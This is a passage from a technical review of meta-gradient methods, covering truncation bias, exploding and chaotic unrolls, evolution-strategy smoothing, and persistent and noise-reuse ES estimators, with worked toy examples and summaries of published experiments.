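They chose two steps because longer windows did not improve the policy. On LIBERO-Long, a set of long robot manipulation tasks, the policy's success rate was 73.9% with one step (K = 1) and 81.3% with two (K = 2). The rates with K = 3 and K = 4 were 80.7% and 80.2%, within run-to-run variation of the K = 2 result.

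Kang and colleagues could compute the exact meta-gradient on two smaller problems, a gridworld and a set of ten robot tasks. They compared its direction with that of the truncated gradient using cosine similarity, which is 1 for gradients that point the same way and 0 for gradients at right angles. At K = 2 the cosine was 0.74 and 0.71, so the truncated gradient was more than 40 degrees off. Longer windows raised the cosine by less than 0.07. They estimated ρ at 0.64 and 0.73. If the error had shrunk by that factor with each extra step, the cosine would have been most of the way to 1 by K = 5. Noise in the estimates could account for some of the shortfall, but the result is poor support for geometric decay.

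The K in *DRILL* also counts steps in an imagined rollout rather than training updates. Each policy update uses a 50-step imagined rollout, and the algorithm keeps the derivative through only two of those steps. Only one policy update comes between the world model and the simulator score. The results are therefore evidence about short windows inside a rollout, and we can infer little from them about how long a change to the weights lasts over thousands of updates.

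### When a longer window is less accurate

Vuorio, Beck and colleagues (2022), in *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients*, see no reason to believe that the bias falls steadily as K grows. They study reinforcement learning, where the learner collects its own training data. An outer parameter changes the weights, which changes the data the learner collects and therefore its later updates. Most meta-gradient methods leave out this effect on the data. A sampling correction restores it by crediting earlier versions of the policy for the data they made more likely, but truncation distorts this correction as well as the ordinary gradient.

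Their doubt is compatible with a bound like Bρᴷ, because a bound can fall at every step while the error beneath it rises for a time. Suppose, in a second toy example, that an act brings a gain of 0.5 and a loss of 0.05 at the next step. At each step after that, the gain halves and the loss shrinks by 5%. The gains and the losses each add up to 1, so the act's total value is zero.

A one-step window gives this act a credit of 0.45, and a four-step window gives it 0.75. The error first drops below its one-step value at K = 16. Until then, longer windows do worse because they take in nearly all of the gain before most of the loss arrives. Yet the error never exceeds 0.95ᴷ, so the assumption in *DRILL* would hold at every window length.

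Vuorio and colleagues measured the bias of truncated gradients on a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses between 30 options with unknown payouts. The outer loop set two learning rates, one for the early updates and one for the rest of an 80-update run. They compared truncated gradients with a precise estimate of the true gradient at 25 settings near the optimum. The bias generally fell as the window grew. But for several window lengths, the spread of the bias overlapped the average at other lengths, which they take as a sign that a longer window may sometimes increase the bias. This evidence is weak, because the same overlap could occur if the bias fell steadily but varied enough between settings.

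The drawback of a long window was much clearer. With the full window and the full sampling correction, the estimate was unbiased, but its variance was several orders of magnitude higher than with a one-step window and no correction. Part of this gap arose because the one-step gradient was about ten times too small.

The correction can also be partial. Vuorio and colleagues tried giving it a fixed weight below 1, and also discounting it so that data collected long before a reward got less credit. The two schemes traded bias against variance about equally well. With truncated windows, a heavier correction raised the bias in some regions and lowered it in others, but it still led the outer loop to better learning rates.

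Their other test used a small gridworld with two objects, one rewarding and one harmful, that swapped roles every 6,400 steps. The outer loop trained a small network to set how strongly training encouraged the policy to act at random. They tried windows of 8, 16, 32 and 64 updates, and the window's length largely determined the kind of solution the outer loop reached. The sampling correction seemed to help with the shorter windows but made learning very slow with the longer ones. They ran three random seeds per setting and caution that their results may not carry over to other problems.

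### Why effects fade slowly in real training

Every update shrinks the effects of earlier ones only if the loss curves upwards in every direction, and steeply enough for the learning rate in use. This condition fails in ordinary neural network training. In a direction where the loss is flat, ρ is exactly 1 and a change to the weights is permanent. Learning from one example per class leaves many flat directions, which would explain why exponential decay disappeared on Omniglot when Shaban and colleagues removed the pull towards a centre.

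A small learning rate also makes an update's effect last longer, even where the loss curves. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a curvature of 0.1, ρ is 0.9999, and an effect takes about 6,900 updates to halve. Kang and colleagues warn that their guarantee becomes uninformative as ρ approaches 1. They suggest weight decay as one remedy, though they report that they never saw the problem. In plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001, a weight decay of 0.0001 alone would take almost seven million updates to halve an effect.

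Effects that pass through the outside world have their own retention factors, which don't depend on the curvature of the loss. If a recommender drives users away and they never return, ρ is 1 for that change, however quickly the weights settle.

Where the loss curves downwards, ρ exceeds 1. Lengthening the window then adds larger and larger terms to the meta-gradient, which can become chaotic.

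## Exploding and chaotic gradients in long unrolls

Gradient descent on a one-dimensional bowl is enough to show how a longer window can go wrong. Suppose the loss is ½w², the weight starts at 1, and training takes K updates with learning rate α. Each update multiplies the weight by 1 − α, so the final loss and its derivative are

L = ½(1 − α)²ᴷ

dL/dα = −K(1 − α)²ᴷ⁻¹

| Updates in the window (K) | dL/dα at α = 1.9 | dL/dα at α = 2.1 |
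|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.35 | 61 |
| 50 | 0.0015 | 626,000 |
| 100 | 0.00000008 | 17 billion |

Both rates make the weight jump across the minimum at every update. At 1.9 it lands 10% closer to the minimum each time, and at 2.1 it lands 10% further away.

The derivative has the right sign in both columns, since a lower learning rate would help in either case, but its size makes it hard to use. At K = 50, if the outer loop subtracts a millionth of the derivative, α goes from 2.1 to about 1.5, which trains well. If it subtracts a hundred-thousandth, α goes to about −4.2, and the weight then grows fivefold at every update. Starting from 1.9, the same two step sizes move α by less than a ten-millionth, so no single step size suits both sides of 2.

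### Explosion and chaos

*Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* (Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues, 2019) derives the general meta-gradient for a learning rate. It is a sum in which a product of matrices I − αH multiplies each earlier gradient. With a window of one update there is no product, and the meta-gradient is minus the inner product of the last two gradients. If those gradients point the same way, the outer loop raises the learning rate, which is sensible because training keeps moving in one direction. In a longer window on a quadratic loss, the matrices are all the same, so the terms can grow exponentially with the length of the window if I − αH stretches some direction.

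A gradient explodes when such a product makes it enormous. A run is chaotic when the weights stay within bounds but tiny differences between it and another run grow until the two no longer resemble each other. The bowl at α = 2.1 has exploding gradients without chaos, because the weight diverges predictably and a slightly different learning rate gives a slightly different rate of growth.

Gradient descent can be chaotic on a loss with two valleys. For example, the loss ¼w⁴ − ½w² has minima at w = 1 and w = −1, and with a learning rate of 2 the update is w ← 3w − 2w³. From almost any start between −1.41 and 1.41, the weight stays in that range but never settles. A small difference in the weight triples at each update on average, so a difference of one millionth becomes as large as the weights themselves after about 13 updates. After 50 updates, the derivative of the loss with respect to the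 starting weight is around 10²³, even though the loss always stays between −0.25 and 0.

The Lyapunov exponent λ measures this growth. It is the average rate per update, on a logarithmic scale, at which a tiny difference between two runs grows:

λ = lim (1/K) · ln ‖J(0→K)‖, as K → ∞

J(0→K) is the product of the Jacobians of the first K updates, and the double bars give the largest factor by which it stretches any direction. The number e^λ is a long-run average of the retention factor. On the bowl, λ is about −0.11 at α = 1.9 and about 0.10 at α = 2.1. In the two-valley example, it is ln 3, or about 1.1. A positive λ makes the gradient explode, and in a run that stays bounded it is the usual sign of chaos.

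λ depends on the whole product, because one update can shrink a direction that the previous one stretched. Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, looked at both the single steps and the product for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot that has to learn to walk. With one random initialization of the control network, many eigenvalues of the single-step Jacobians were larger than 1 in size, and the largest eigenvalue of the product grew exponentially with the number of steps. When they shrank the same initial weights to a hundredth of their size, the eigenvalues stayed close to 1 and the product hardly grew.

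### How the outer loss becomes jagged

In the 2019 paper, Metz and colleagues plotted the outer loss for increasingly long windows. Their simplest case is a one-dimensional loss, (w − 4)(w − 3)w², with a shallow valley at 0 and a deeper one near 3.6. Gradient descent with momentum starts at −1.2, on the far side of the shallow valley. With low momentum, the weight settles in the shallow valley. With more momentum, it crosses into the deeper one, and with even more, it swings between the two before settling in one of them.

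The final loss varies smoothly with the momentum after a few updates, but after many updates it has near-vertical cliffs at the momentum values where the run switches valleys. On either side of a cliff, training has almost converged, so the exact gradient is close to zero, even though the loss is about 3 lower on one side than on the other. The gradient is therefore tiny almost everywhere and enormous in a thin strip, so it gives the outer loop little guidance.

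They found the same sensitivity in a small neural network trained for 40 updates with the Adam optimizer. They tried 100 learning rates between 0.1469 and 0.1484, a range of about 1%, and kept all randomness fixed. The runs stayed together at first, then separated and ended with drastically different weights. These learning rates are extreme, since 0.001 was close to the best value in another of their experiments, which used a small two-layer network. The result therefore shows that such divergence is possible, but it is only weak evidence about ordinary settings. When the learned optimizer was a neural network, the outer loss became visibly rougher as the window grew from 5 to 10 to 20 updates.

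In the 2021 paper, Metz and colleagues measured how this affects the gradient. They used a learned optimizer of the same design to train a two-layer network with 32 hidden units on MNIST. Every update used the same batch of images, to remove the randomness of ordinary training. The outer loss was the average log loss over the window. As they moved the optimizer's weights along a line, the outer loss again formed a smooth curve for short windows and a mixture of smooth and jagged stretches for long ones.

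They then added small random changes, with a standard deviation of 0.01, to the optimizer's weights and computed how much the meta-gradient varied between draws. At some points on the line, its variance grew modestly with window length. At others, including one only 0.008 from the starting point, it grew exponentially. Many random directions gave flat, well-behaved curves, and they chose this line from ten candidates because it showed the instability clearly. The experiment therefore shows that unstable regions exist close to stable ones, but not how common they are. Metz and colleagues add that optimization tends to move towards unstable regions, so starting in a stable one may not be enough.

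### Smoothing the outer loss

Keeping the window short avoids the explosion but brings back truncation bias. In the 2019 experiments, Metz and colleagues tuned Adam's learning rate on MNIST, starting from 0.001, over runs of 10,000 updates cut into consecutive windows. With very short windows, the outer loop lowered the learning rate and the outer loss rose. With windows of 1,000 or 10,000 updates, it raised the rate and the loss fell. The gradient from the first updates of a run pushes the rate up strongly, while the gradient from later updates pushes it down weakly. The summed gradients from the short windows tended to point the opposite way from the true gradient.

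Their remedy was to change the outer loss. They replaced L(φ) with a smoothed objective, the average loss over small random changes of the outer parameters:

L̄(φ) = E[L(φ + σn)]

Here n is a vector of independent standard normal random numbers, and σ sets the size of the changes. They used σ² = 0.01.

One way to estimate the gradient of this objective is to draw several values of n, backpropagate through the unroll at each perturbed φ, and average the results. Another is evolution strategies (ES), which evaluates only the loss at the perturbed points and averages L(φ + σn) · n/σ. Both give the same gradient on average, but one can be far noisier than the other.

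A simple function from the 2021 paper shows why. Metz and colleagues add a sine-wave ripple of height 0.1 to a wide bowl, (x/10)², and smooth the sum with σ = 0.3. If the ripple goes through ten radians per unit of x, its slope reaches 1, whereas the bowl's slope at x = 10 is only 0.2. Smoothing shrinks the ripple to about 1% of its height, so the smoothed loss is practically the bowl. Backpropagation still samples the ripple's slopes, and making the ripple ten times finer raises the variance of the gradient estimate about a hundredfold. ES uses only loss values, which the ripple never changes by more than 0.1, so its variance stays about the same.

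This depends on the loss being bounded. If the loss stays within a range of width R under every perturbation, the smoothed objective has a slope of at most about 0.4R/σ in any direction, regardless of the window's length. With R = 0.25 and σ = 0.1, the slope cannot exceed 1. The loss on the bowl at the start of this section is unbounded. With σ = 0.1 and α = 1.9, about one perturbation in 44 puts the learning rate above 2.1, where the loss after 50 updates is more than 6,800. Those cases alone add over 150 to the smoothed loss, although the loss at 1.9 itself is about 0.00001. Smoothing therefore drives the outer loop away from the edge of stability. This is harmless on the bowl, where the best rate is 1, but if the best setting lies near an edge, smoothing will move the optimum to a safer and slightly worse one.

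In 2019, Metz and colleagues combined the two estimates, weighting each by the inverse of its variance:

g = (g_bp/v_bp + g_es/v_es) / (1/v_bp + 1/v_es)

The subscript bp stands for backpropagation, and v is the variance. At the start of outer training, the variance of the backpropagation estimate was about five orders of magnitude lower than that of ES, but later it was about twenty orders of magnitude higher. The formula then gave backpropagation a weight of roughly 10⁻²⁰, so almost all of the gradient came from ES.

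They also lengthened the window during outer training, from 50 updates to 10,000 over 5,000 outer updates. The resulting optimizer trained a convolutional network with about 20,000 weights. On most of 100 held-out tasks, it beat a version of Adam with eight tuned settings. Using only one of the two estimators gave worse and less stable results. Fixed windows of 10 or 100 updates converged poorly, and a fixed window of 1,000 gave results that varied widely between random seeds. The growing schedule still reached windows ten times as long, possibly because the outer loop had already moved to steadier settings by then.

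Much of the same team then stopped backpropagating through the unroll. *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues, 2020) describes the outer loss as "extremely non-smooth" and trains a learned optimizer on about 6,000 tasks with ES alone. The team began with windows of 240 to 360 updates and ran the training on 1,024 multi-core machines. When progress stalled, they switched to persistent evolution strategies (PES), which removes truncation bias but gives a noisier gradient.

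### A narrow band of useful windows

Truncation also helps with exploding gradients, since a shorter window leaves out the longest products. In the 2021 paper, Metz and colleagues tried it on the Ant robot over runs of 400 simulator steps. Backpropagating through all 400 steps produced no useful policy, despite an extensive search over settings. With very short windows, the robot typically lunged a short distance and ended on its feet. It learned to walk only with window lengths in a narrow range between these extremes.

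Gradient clipping, which caps the size of the gradient, did not make training with the full window work at any tested combination of learning rate and clipping strength. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that does not differentiate through the simulator, easily beat every run that did.

These steps are a robot's movements, not updates to a model's weights, so the width of the band doesn't carry over to meta-learning. But the failure at both ends matches the learned-optimizer results, where short windows converged poorly and a long fixed window gave erratic results.

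### Making training smooth enough to differentiate through

The people who design a training run can change it, whereas a robot simulator has to respect physics. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) bases a more optimistic answer on this difference. Its method computes exact meta-gradients through whole training runs by storing a few states and replaying the rest, so memory grows only with the logarithm of the run's length. On standard training routines, the gradients were often infinite and generally unhelpful.

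They looked for routines whose results change steadily when the set-up changes, and they call such routines metasmooth. To test a routine, they train three models. The first uses the original set-up, the second shifts the set-up by a small amount h in a random direction, and the third shifts it by 2h. Let Δᵢ be the change in weight i from the first model to the second, Δ′ᵢ the change from the second to the third, and dᵢ the size of the total change. The score is

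S = Σ dᵢ · sign(Δᵢ) · sign(Δ′ᵢ) / Σ dᵢ

A score of 1 means every weight kept moving in the same direction. If weights accounting for a tenth of the total change reversed direction, the score would be 0.8. The test doesn't use the meta-gradient, so numerical errors in computing it can't affect the result. The test also covers a finite shift, which matters because an outer update moves the settings by a finite amount.

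Engstrom and colleagues compared variants of a small image network, ResNet-9, trained on CIFAR-10. Widening the layers, placing batch normalization (a rescaling of each layer's values) before the nonlinearities, and scaling down the network's final output all raised the metasmoothness score. The most metasmooth variants were nearly as accurate as the best ones. A higher score strongly predicted how well the outer loop could optimize through the training run.

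With these changes, following the meta-gradient worked on several problems:

- To poison a training set, they altered 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 images. Test accuracy fell from 92% to 78%, while the best earlier attack lowered it by less than one percentage point under the same constraints.
- To select fine-tuning data for Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, they optimized how often each example appeared. Accuracy rose from 35.2% to 36.7% on the reasoning benchmark BBH and from 41.2% to 42.5% on the knowledge benchmark MMLU, compared with training on all the data.
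- To find a learning-rate schedule for CIFAR-10, they started from a constant rate. After 50 outer updates, the schedule matched the best of more than 1,000 that they had tried by grid search.

The schedule addresses the earlier failures most directly, because a learning rate affects the final model only through the path training takes. The poisoning experiment also tested whether the result depended on the smooth routine. Training a standard network on the poisoned images still reduced accuracy from 92.8% to 82.6%. Part of what the outer loop learned from the smooth routine therefore applied to the ordinary one, though the damage was smaller.

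Differentiating through a training update takes two to three times as many operations as an ordinary backward pass, and the method's outer updates have to run one after another, whereas a grid search can run in parallel. Engstrom and colleagues advise against the method for settings with few dimensions. Their search for smooth variants covered one small network, and the score tests one direction from one starting point.

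*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that Ilyas co-wrote, uses shorter windows. Driss and colleagues learn how much weight to give each training example, mainly for reward models, which predict which of two responses people will prefer. They compute exact meta-gradients, typically through segments of 5–10% of a run, and carry the model's parameters from one segment to the next. Shorter segments allow more outer updates per run, so learning the example weights takes less compute. Segments of only a few updates did significantly worse, which Driss and colleagues suggest may explain some earlier negative results on weighting data. For a model with half a billion parameters, the learned weights lowered the test loss on science and coding questions from 0.663 to 0.557.

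Some outer loops still need direct protection against unstable runs. *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules* (2026) describes an outer loop that learns the coefficients of a formula for updating a network's weights. It was sensitive to the length of the unroll, so the researchers increased that length gradually. They also stopped a run as soon as any weight became too large or too small, mainly to keep the gradient from exploding or vanishing. The length of the unroll therefore depends partly on how stable the current formula is.

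### What sets the upper limit on K

If λ is positive, a window of K updates amplifies its earliest effects by about e^(λK). An outer loop that tolerates amplification by a factor C can therefore use a window of about (ln C)/λ updates. For C = 1,000, that is 69 updates if λ is 0.1 and about 6,900 if λ is 0.001. Raising C from a thousand to a million only doubles the window, so making training more stable usually helps more than making the outer loop more tolerant.

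For the same reason, taking more samples allows only slightly longer unrolls. A hundred times as many samples reduce the noise tenfold, which at λ = 0.1 allows only 23 more updates. The common 32-bit number format also limits the length, because its largest number is about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and an effect that grows with λ = 0.1 passes that after roughly 890 updates. This is one way a standard training run could produce the infinite gradients that Engstrom and colleagues saw.

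λ is not a fixed property of a model. It changes with the outer parameters, as the 2021 measurements show, and so the longest usable window can change while the outer loop runs. Lowering the inner learning rate can restore stability, but training then moves more slowly, and covering the same progress takes more updates.

When λ is negative, exploding gradients do not limit the length of the unroll, but the error of the derivative can still grow at first, as Mehmood and colleagues found for inner loops that converge to a single solution. Each update multiplies the existing error in the derivative by ρ and adds a new error proportional to the distance between the current weights and the solution. That distance is also multiplied by ρ at each update, so after k updates the added errors total at most a constant times kρᵏ⁻¹. For ρ = 0.99, kρᵏ⁻¹ rises until about the hundredth update, where it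 is 37 times its value after the first, and returns to that first value after about 645 updates. Truncation can make the derivative more accurate in this setting because it leaves out the early updates, which happened furthest from the solution.

ES removes the limit that λ imposes as long as the loss stays bounded, but each sample measures the slope in only one random direction, so in theory the number of samples needed grows with the number of outer parameters. A full-horizon estimate also still requires running every inner update before the outer parameters can change. With ES, the computing budget is therefore the main limit on K, which is a reason to look for estimators that recover long-run effects from short windows.

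## Unbiased gradients from short unrolls

ES can update φ far more often with short windows than with full training runs, but short windows bring back truncation bias. PES and its successors remove this bias while keeping the short windows.

### Why ES on a short window stays biased

In practice, ES usually trains two copies for each random perturbation ε (σn in the earlier notation), one with φ + ε and one with φ − ε. It estimates the gradient from the difference in their losses:

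ĝ = ε · [L(φ + ε) − L(φ − ε)] / 2σ²

Each perturbed copy is a particle. Pairing the particles this way, known as antithetic sampling, cancels the part of the loss that each pair shares and greatly reduces the noise.

Truncated ES applies the formula to K updates at a time. All particles start each window from the same weights, and each trains for K updates with its own perturbed φ. The outer loop then discards the resulting weights and trains the shared weights for K updates with the unperturbed φ, so a perturbation's effect on the weights is lost before it can change later losses. As with truncated backpropagation, the estimate captures only the effect of φ within a window.

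### The PES estimator

Vicol and colleagues derive PES by treating φ as if it could differ from one inner update to the next. Let φ₁, φ₂, …, φ_N be the copies of φ that updates 1 to N use. They all have the same value, but the total loss is now a function of N separate inputs, and the meta-gradient is the sum of its derivatives with respect to each copy. ES can estimate all of these derivatives together by giving every copy its own independent perturbation and multiplying the loss by the sum of the perturbations:

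ĝ = (1/σ²) · (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_N) · L(φ₁ + ε₁, …, φ_N + ε_N)

The total loss is the sum of the losses Lₜ at the individual updates, and Lₜ depends only on the copies up to φₜ. The product of Lₜ with any later perturbation averages to zero, so the estimator can leave those products out:

ĝ = (1/σ²) · Σ ξₜ · Lₜ, where ξₜ = ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₜ

Here ξ is the accumulated perturbation. The term for update t contains nothing from later in the run, so the outer loop can use it straight away. The practical algorithm draws one perturbation per window instead of one per update. Each particle has its own weights and its own ξ, which starts at zero, and every window goes through the same steps:

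1. Draw a new ε for each pair of particles and give +ε to one and −ε to the other.
2. Train each particle for K updates from its own weights, using φ plus its perturbation, and add up its losses.
3. Add the new perturbation to the particle's ξ.
4. Multiply the particle's loss by ξ/σ², average over all particles, and use the result to update φ.
5. Keep the weights and ξ for the next window. At the end of the run, after N updates, reset both.

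Unlike truncated ES, PES keeps the perturbed weights from one window to the next and multiplies the loss by ξ instead of the latest ε. Suppose ε₁, the perturbation in the first window, lowers the loss in the tenth. The weights carry its effect to the tenth window, and ξ still contains ε₁, so multiplying the loss by ξ picks up the relationship. The other nine perturbations in ξ are unrelated to this effect and average out, but they add noise.

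### Two windows by hand

Suppose the meta-parameter φ sets the strength of an action that raises the loss by φ in the current window and lowers it by 3φ in the next. In a run of two windows, the first loss is φ₁ and the second is φ₂ − 3φ₁, where φ₁ and φ₂ are the values of φ used in each window. When both equal φ, the total loss is φ + φ − 3φ = −φ, so the true meta-gradient is −1 and the outer loop should raise φ.

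Let φ be 1 and σ be 0.1. PES draws its perturbations from a normal distribution, but choosing +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability gives the same average here and is easier to follow. The table shows the two combinations in which the first perturbation is positive. The other two are mirror images and give the same estimates. Each loss difference is the loss of one particle minus that of its mirrored partner.

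| ε₁, ε₂ | Loss difference, window 1 | Estimate, window 1 | Loss difference, window 2 | ξ in window 2 | Estimate, window 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1, +0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.2 | −4 |
| +0.1, −0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | −0.8 | 0 | 0 |

The estimate for the second window averages −2, so the total is 1 − 2 = −1, which is correct. Truncated ES starts both particles in the second window from the same weights, so their losses differ only because of ε₂. It estimates 1 in each window, for a total of 2, so the outer loop lowers φ.

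Changing only one part of truncated ES would not help. If the particles kept their perturbed weights but the estimator multiplied by ε₂ alone, the second window would give −2 or 4, averaging 1. If the estimator used ξ but restarted both particles from shared weights, the second window would give 2 or 0, again averaging 1.

### What the guarantee covers

Vicol and colleagues prove that PES is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of a smoothed objective, and of the true gradient if the loss is quadratic in the copies of φ. Li, Harrison and colleagues (2023) point out in *Variance-Reduced Gradient Estimation via Noise-Reuse in Online Evolution Strategies* that this smoothing differs slightly from that of full-run ES. Full-run ES averages the loss over runs in which the perturbation to φ stays constant throughout each run, whereas PES averages over runs in which it changes at every window. If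 a loss penalized changes in φ between windows, the penalty would appear in PES's smoothed objective but not in full-run ES's.

The guarantee also holds only up to the objective horizon N. PES resets the weights and ξ at the end of the run, so its gradient estimate leaves out any effects that would have appeared later.

The outer loss can be the sum of the losses at each step of the horizon or only the final loss. The sum favours fast learning, while the final loss favours the lowest end point, even if training is slower to get there. To optimize only the final loss, Vicol and colleagues define each step's loss as the change since the previous step, so that the changes add up to the final loss. They cite Beatson and Adams (2019) for this method.

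The last condition is that φ stays fixed during the run. PES breaks it in normal use because the outer loop updates φ after every window, and the resulting hysteresis makes the gradient slightly wrong. Suppose the loss in the second window is φ₁², where φ₁ is the value of φ in the first window, and the outer loop lowers φ from 1 to 0.5 between the windows. The particles' weights come from a first window with φ at about 1, so PES estimates a slope of 2, whereas the slope for a run with φ at 0.5 throughout is 1.

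The size of this error depends on how far φ moves while earlier updates still affect the run. A shorter window allows more changes of φ per run, up to 500 for a run of 5,000 updates with K = 10. Removing hysteresis entirely would require a full run for every outer update, and short windows are meant to avoid that delay.

There is little theory on hysteresis. Li and colleagues assume in their analysis that there is none, and they know of only one convergence study that includes it. They saw little sign of it in their experiments, where their short-window method beat full-run ES, which has no hysteresis. That is reassuring for those problems, but it is only weak evidence about outer loops that change φ quickly.

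### A test with the wrong sign in short windows

The influence-balancing task makes truncation bias easy to see. It has 23 agents in a row, each holding one number. At every step, each agent keeps half its number and adds half of its right-hand neighbour's. The ten leftmost agents also add θ, the single parameter to learn, and the other 13 subtract it. The aim is to bring the leftmost agent's number to 1.

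If θ stays constant, the leftmost number settles at −6θ, because the 13 negative signals outweigh the ten positive ones, so the right value of θ is −1/6. But the positive signals have less distance to travel, so over a few steps a higher θ appears to raise the leftmost number. Vicol and colleagues start θ at 0.5, where the number would settle at −3. Training with a short window then increases θ, which eventually pushes the number further down.

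A signal needs two steps on average to move one place, so it crosses the whole row in about 44 steps. The window has to be much longer than that, because updates late in a window get credit only for their quick, positive effects. Once the numbers have settled, the sum of every update's effects on all later losses in its window has the right sign only if the window is longer than about 110 steps.

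This threshold fits the results in *Unbiasing Truncated Backpropagation Through Time* (Tallec and Ollivier, 2017), where truncated backpropagation diverged with windows of 10 and 100 steps and converged with 200. PES with 1,000 particles performed almost identically to an exact gradient. The PES experiments and a later paper from 2023 give conflicting results on whether a window of 100 moves θ in the right direction, perhaps because 100 is so close to the threshold.

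### Learning rates and learned optimizers

Vicol and colleagues then tested the methods on the learning-rate schedule that Wu and colleagues had used on MNIST. The run lasted 5,000 updates, the outer loss was the sum of the training losses, and the windows were 10 or 100 updates long. With 1,000 particles, PES found the right region of settings, while truncated ES ended up in a worse one. PES also found good settings when the objective was accuracy on held-out images, which backpropagation can't optimize directly because accuracy changes in jumps.

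A different toy problem shows that removing truncation bias isn't always enough. The outer loop tuned a learning-rate schedule over 100 updates on a two-dimensional loss with many local minima. Methods that compute an unbiased gradient of the original loss got stuck because the outer loss was jagged. Truncated ES, which smooths the outer loss, got further but was still biased. PES smooths the loss without truncation bias, and it reached a substantially better schedule.

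In another experiment, Vicol and colleagues tuned the strength of a penalty on large weights in a linear regression, which changes the solution itself. They report that truncation can bias this kind of setting, while PES reached the correct value from every starting point with a window of one update and four particles. Raghu and colleagues suggest that short look-ahead mostly harms settings that control speed. The regression problem is very small, but it shows that settings that change the solution are not always safe.

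In one test, a small network acted as a learned optimizer and trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 for 1,000 updates. With windows of only four updates, PES reached lower average training losses than truncated ES, and its results varied less between starting points. In Swimmer, a simulated robot task with episodes of 1,000 steps, truncated ES failed with windows of 100 steps. PES with the same windows performed as well as full-episode ES with slightly fewer total steps.

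### How the noise grows

ξ is a sum of ever more perturbations, so the later windows of a long run produce noisier estimates. Vicol and colleagues work out how much noisier in some simple cases. Let P be the number of outer parameters, W = N/K the number of windows per run, and ‖g‖ the length of the true gradient. For one pair of particles over a complete run, they find a total variance of about

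‖g‖² · (PW/2 + P/2), if the windows' gradients are unrelated

‖g‖² · (P/2W + P/2), if the windows' gradients are identical

These formulas leave out terms without P and assume that φ affects only the losses in its own window. Li and colleagues used a learned optimizer with 1,762 outer parameters. With that many parameters and 100 windows, the variance is about 89,000 times ‖g‖² when the gradients are unrelated and 890 times when they are identical, compared with 1,763 times for ES on the full run. If φ also affects later windows, the variance can grow with the square of W when the gradients are unrelated, but it shrinks as W grows when they are identical.

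Real problems fall in between. In a tiny recurrent network reading 10,000 characters of English text, dividing the text into more windows reduced the variance at first, then increased it in proportion to the number of windows. PES can reduce the variance by one to two orders of magnitude if it also backpropagates through the latest window and uses ES only for the effects of earlier ones. This requires a differentiable loss and enough memory to store the steps of that window.

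### One perturbation for the whole run

In PES, the window sets both how often the outer loop gets an estimate and how often the particles get new noise. Li and colleagues separate the two by letting the noise change after any multiple of K updates, up to the length of the run, and show how to get an unbiased gradient in each case. Each choice smooths the objective slightly differently. Their preferred method, noise-reuse ES, keeps the same perturbation ε for the whole run. It no longer needs ξ, because a particle's accumulated effect all comes from that one ε.

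In the two-window example, noise-reuse ES would use the perturbation +0.1 in both windows. The loss difference in the second window is always −0.4, and multiplying it by 0.1/0.02 gives −2 for every draw, whereas PES gives either −4 or 0. Normally distributed perturbations would add some variation to both estimates.

Li and colleagues prove that one perturbation per run gives the lowest variance of any noise schedule in this family, assuming that the loss difference between paired particles is linear in the perturbations. The part of the variance that depends on the schedule is a sum of squared differences between the contributions of separate noise periods, so it is zero when there is only one period. Changing the noise during a run gives a separate estimate of the effect of φ in each part of the run, but this increases the variance, and the outer loop uses only the total.

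Vicol, Kolter and Swersky independently arrived at essentially the same method in *Low-Variance Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with ES-Single* (2023). They show that its variance over a complete run is (P + 1)‖g‖², the same as for full-run ES, however many windows the run has. In their measurements, PES had slightly lower variance than ES-Single when a run had 10 to 100 windows and much higher variance with more. This is consistent with the theorem of Li and colleagues, which concerns an estimate from one window at a random point in the run. Vicol and colleagues measured the variance of the summed estimates from all windows of a run, where PES can have lower variance because its fresh noise makes the errors of different windows partly cancel.

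One of the 2023 experiments shows the separate effects of bias and variance. The outer loop trained a learned optimizer to train a small image classifier on Fashion-MNIST for 5,000 updates, split into 500 windows of 10. Truncated ES failed, which Vicol and colleagues attribute to truncation bias. PES also did poorly, because ξ had accumulated hundreds of perturbations, which made its estimates too noisy. ES-Single did much better than both. The experiment covered one task and one kind of optimizer, and the explanations rest on known properties of the estimators, not on gradient measurements from the experiment.

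ES-Single also did better than PES in other tests. On the influence-balancing task, which never resets, PES became unstable with fewer particles than the 1,000 used before, while ES-Single worked with four. Both methods were also used to train a recurrent network with 42,804 parameters to copy strings of bits, using windows of a single step. The network trained with ES-Single learned to copy much longer strings.

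Li and colleagues trained a learned optimizer with 1,762 parameters over runs of 1,000 updates on Fashion-MNIST. PES took five times as long as noise-reuse ES, and full-run ES nine times as long, to reach a loss that noise-reuse ES reached early on. Truncated ES never reached that loss. One noise-reuse gradient estimate used 200 inner updates across all particles, a fifth of the length of a single run.

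They also tested noise-reuse ES on two simulated robots, Swimmer and Half Cheetah, with episodes of 1,000 steps. Truncated ES solved neither task, and PES solved only Swimmer, more slowly than noise-reuse ES. Full-episode ES took 10 and 60 times as long as noise-reuse ES on the two tasks. These figures count only steps that have to run one after another, so they assume perfect parallel hardware.

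The main advantage over full-run ES is that many noise-reuse particles can work on different parts of a run at the same time. The same number of inner updates can then produce an outer update after K steps instead of N. The average can also be less noisy than a full-run estimate that uses the same computation, if the gradients from different windows point in similar directions. Li and colleagues expect this in most real problems, since a change that helps one window often helps the others. Agreement between windows is less likely when immediate and later gains conflict, as in influence balancing.

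With noise reuse, the variance still depends on P. With 42,804 outer parameters, one pair of particles gives a variance of about 43,000 times ‖g‖², so the outer loop has to average over many pairs or many outer updates.

### Random window lengths

Tallec and Ollivier remove truncation bias without ES by backpropagating through windows of random length. At each step, their method cuts the backward pass with some probability c, and otherwise multiplies the gradient flowing back through that step by 1/(1 − c). With c fixed at 0.1, a gradient term that passes back through ten steps is kept with probability 0.35 and multiplied by 2.9 when kept, so on average it equals its untruncated value.

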